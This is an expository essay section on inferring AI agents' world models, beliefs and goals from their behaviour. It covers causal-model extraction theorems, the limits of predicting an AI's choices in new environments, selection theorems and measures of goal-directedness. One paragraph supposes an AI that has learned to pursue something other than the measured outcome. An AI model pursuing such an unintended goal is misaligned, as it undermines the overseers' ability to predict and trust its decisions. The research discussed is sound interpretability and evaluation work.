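Suppose a medical AI decides whether to treat patients for an infection. Treating an infected patient has a utility of 1, treating anyone else −1, and doing nothing 0. To find out how common the AI thinks the infection is, we tell it that a drug has already cleared any infection from a randomly chosen fraction p of the patients, and we raise p until it stops treating them. If it thinks that a fraction q had the infection before the drug, it should treat as long as (1−p)q is above 0.5. If it stops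 at p = 0.2, then q = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction also uses the point at which a choice switches, but to find a utility from known probabilities rather than a probability from known utilities.

Richens and Everitt's procedure can be used to infer a whole network of causes from an agent's choices. It uses *local interventions*, which change a variable without regard to the values of the others, and random mixtures of these. If the agent chooses optimally under all of them, its choices determine the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility, including variables it never observes, except in finely tuned cases. If its expected utility is up to δ below the maximum, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect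 the environment, such as classifying patients, and only tasks where the best choice depends on what the environment is like. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it to decisions that do affect the environment.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act over many steps. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, that the agent sees the current state, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

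To illustrate the extraction, suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. We instruct a robot to press it ten times and make the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one of these results with its first move. When r is 6, an ideal robot chooses "more than 6", which succeeds 65% of the time. When r is 7, it chooses "at most 7", which succeeds 62% of the time. From this switch alone, we can infer that the button opens the door between about 65% and 74% of the time. Goals with more presses would narrow the range.

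In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. With P = 0.01 it is at most 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent needn't have learned that this transition can happen. Longer goals reduce the error even for an agent that often fails. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. It can choose perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely.

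The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents always failed completely at some goals, so the guaranteed bound was useless. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues compare their method, which derives a model of the environment from a policy and a goal, with two others. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Each method requires two of these to find the third, so a policy alone reveals neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs.

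### Does the agent contain the model?

The theorem shows that anyone with the agent's complete policy could calculate the model from it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. We could extract the button's 70% by finding where the table's entries switch, although the number 0.7 appears nowhere in it. The theorem doesn't rule out such a table, but the table would be far too large to build for most environments, which is a good reason to expect real agents to work differently.

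The result still shows more than a representation theorem does. Such a theorem may let us assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs needn't be true. The extracted model, however, is approximately true, so the agent must have got the information in it from somewhere. On the behavioural reading, that may be enough for belief, because to believe that the button works 70% of the time is to bet accordingly. A mentalist will want to find a state that the agent draws on in many decisions.

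Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activations represented the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training, so the model was using the representation to make its predictions.

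Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt its behaviour consistently when we alter its world model already assumes that it has one. This criticism would be fair if the researchers had assumed consistency, but the Othello experiment tested for it, and the predictions could have turned out wrong.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

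Richens and Everitt recover an agent's model from its choices under a huge range of changes to its environment. An observer who wants to predict what an AI will do after deployment usually has much less evidence. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what such an observer can infer about an AI's behaviour in one environment from its behaviour in another. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the AI is observed. They use the model to represent the AI's decisions, without claiming that the AI works this way inside.

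In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and has learned exactly how often each succeeds. Doctors then want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the blood pressure that 40% of patients had naturally. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen:

| | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: the 40% with this blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
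| Observed: the other 60% | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by the second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond once a drug had changed their blood pressure. The patients who already had this blood pressure contribute 0.2 to the difference between B's success rate and A's. The rest could change that difference by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the overall difference could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

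If 90% of patients had this blood pressure naturally, and A and B succeeded with them at the same rates as before, B's advantage would be at least 0.35 on every model that fits the evidence. We could then predict that the AI won't choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that we can rule out a decision when some alternative has higher expected utility on every model compatible with the evidence. Watching the AI in several environments tightens the limits. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, we can't rule out any decision.

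They also ask whether we can infer how fair an AI thinks its decisions are. They call a decision fair to a patient if its utility would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. They prove that no behaviour could show that the AI considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them close to fair.

All of this assumes that the AI wants the outcome we measure. If it has learned to pursue something else, and we don't know how that relates to the measured outcome, we can no longer set these limits. We can set weaker ones if we know, for example, that at least 90% of patients who recover by our measure also recover by the AI's standard. B's advantage by that standard is then at least −0.64, compared with −0.4 before.

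### What would selection produce?

In 2021, Wentworth proposed a programme to find *selection theorems*. These would show what internal structure to expect in an agent that training, evolution or a market has selected for doing well in some range of environments. The programme should explain, for instance, in what sense a bacterium resembles an expected utility maximiser and a rock doesn't.

Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem, an older result, shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system it controls in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing could meet this condition, so the theorem does not show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. People often read it that way, which makes it sound like a selection theorem.

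*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves stronger results along the lines of Wentworth's programme. They apply to agents that may act at random and that do well on average rather than at every goal. The proofs turn prediction into bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse side one time in ten wins 74% of the time, which is 7.5% less often than if it always picked the better side. So an agent whose average shortfall on such bets is no more than 7.5% must pick the better side at least 90% of the time. Nayebi uses this to recover the environment's probabilities, with an error that has one part proportional to the average shortfall and another that shrinks as goals get longer.

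The same method applies to agents that see only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues had left this case open, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also addresses it. Suppose a robot reaches one of two corridors that look identical, depending on an earlier turn, and only one of them leads to a charger. If the robot reliably bets correctly on whether it will find the charger, it can't be in the same memory state in both corridors. We can therefore infer something about the inside of the agent, but only that the two memory states differ. Nayebi stresses that agents need only the distinctions that their tasks test, so the robot can forget which corridor it is in if nothing it does depends on that.

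These theorems are about prediction and memory. They don't show that selection will give an agent an internal goal, because the researcher sets the goals. Selection can also produce numbers that look like beliefs although nobody holds them. Traders who misprice stock options lose money to those who don't, and an analyst can use the resulting option prices to calculate a probability for each future price of the stock. No trader needs to have these probabilities in mind. The probabilities combine how likely each stock price is with how much traders would value money if the stock reached that price, as in the farmer's case.

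### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

We can ask how well having a goal explains a system's behaviour, rather than which goal it has. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this with a method based on Dennett's view that some systems are best described by their mechanism and others by their beliefs and goals. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour, and illustrates this with an object moving around a small grid.

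Suppose the object moves right six times and stops at a lamp. "It goes to the lamp" and "it moves right six times" both predict this well. If we start it on the other side of the lamp and it moves left, the first description predicts its movement much better. As with the traveller and his free tour, what the system would do in other conditions matters more than any single path.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a given utility function predicts a system's choices. For each achievable level of expected utility, it finds the most random policy that reaches that level. The system's score depends on how accurately the best of these policies predicts the system's choices. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two doors, with a utility of 1 for the door with a parcel behind it and 0 for the other. If the robot picks the parcel 80% of the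 time, the policy that also picks it 80% of the time predicts each choice 0.28 bits better than a 50/50 guess. If the robot always picks the parcel, the improvement is 1 bit.

A robot that never picks the parcel also gets 1 bit, because an expected utility of 0 is one of the achievable levels. The measure therefore shows that the parcel affects the robot's behaviour, and the best-fitting policy shows that the robot avoids it. But we can't tell whether the robot wants to avoid parcels or wants them and plans in exactly the wrong way, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

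Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without choosing a particular utility function. One version of their measure takes the probability of arriving at a given policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and divides this by the probability of drawing that policy at random.

For example, suppose a robot can go through one door to a single room, or through another to a hall with three rooms. If we give each room a random reward, the best room is off the hall three times in four. A random policy goes to the hall only half the time, so policies that go to the hall score 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and policies that go to the single room score 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The score is a good reply to the point that every behaviour fits some utility function, because it reflects whether the robot's behaviour fits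 many of them or only a few. But if we attached the random rewards to the doors instead of the rooms, both kinds of policy would score 1. As the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) suggests, a system's score may depend on who is measuring it.

Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate this ratio in 10,000 small random environments. Policies with high scores tended to keep more states within reach and to stay put less often. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring its predictions on every token (a word or part of a word) of each text, on ten random tokens, or on only one. A classifier could then tell from the models' internal activations which kind of scoring each had received, even when it was trained on models that had learned from different problems. Scoring one token was meant to resemble a rare reward, which requires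 planning ahead. But the classifier might have detected only how the models were trained, since there was no separate evidence that those scored on one token had acquired goals.

### When would an internal state be a preference?

Looking inside a system can provide evidence that its policy can't, but we first need to decide what to look for. For a functionalist such as Beck, a preference is whatever plays the right causal role, and the cases so far suggest what that role involves:

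- *It ranks outcomes.* We can read off from the state which of two outcomes the system favours, including outcomes that we didn't use to find the state. The probes for utilities in language models provide some evidence of this. As Richens and colleagues point out, though, when researchers train a probe to find something, it can be unclear whether the information is in the system, the probe or both together.
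- *It controls choices.* If we alter the state, many choices change together, in the way the new ranking implies. This was true of the number the calculator stored for $40. For a language model, the altered ranking should also affect what the model does with tools and a budget, as well as its answers to questions about which outcome it prefers.
- *It works through beliefs.* If a delivery robot wants to deliver parcels and learns that a bridge has closed, it should take another route while the state itself stays the same. A tendency to turn left at the bridge wouldn't adapt in this way. Altering the state also shouldn't change the robot's predictions. If we make parcels matter more to it, it shouldn't start to expect less traffic.
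- *It can fail to determine a choice.* If something interferes between the state and the action, the robot should take the wrong route while its ranking stays the same and continues to guide its other choices. Otherwise, we have no reason to distinguish the preference from the choice.

The third condition helps us choose between the two combinations of beliefs and utilities that fit the farmer's choices. If the state that represents a 0.8 chance of rain also produces her forecasts when she has nothing at stake, we have a reason to call it a belief, and to attribute whatever else explains her choices to her utilities.

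It also helps with the four descriptions of the delivery robot. If a ranking of routes by parcels delivered controls the robot's choices, and it changes route when it learns that another would deliver more, we can reject the descriptions on which it wants nothing or wants only to drive the first route. The description with negative rewards is harder to reject. If the robot stores −9, −6 and −2 and picks the lowest, we could describe it as wanting few deliveries and planning badly, or as wanting many and recording them with a minus sign. No experiment on its internals could show which is right, because both describe the same mechanism. It seems best to say that a system wants what it would bring about if it had accurate information and time to plan. The robot then wants to deliver parcels, whatever signs it uses. This is a rule about what to call a goal, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann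 said we need.

The calculator easily meets the first, second and fourth conditions. It also meets the third, in a minimal way, because it uses the same stored utilities whatever probabilities we give it. Some mentalists will therefore accept that it has simple preferences. Those who deny that it wants money need a further condition, such as being able to feel something or to reflect on what it wants. Experiments on what controls the calculator's choices may not show whether it meets that condition.
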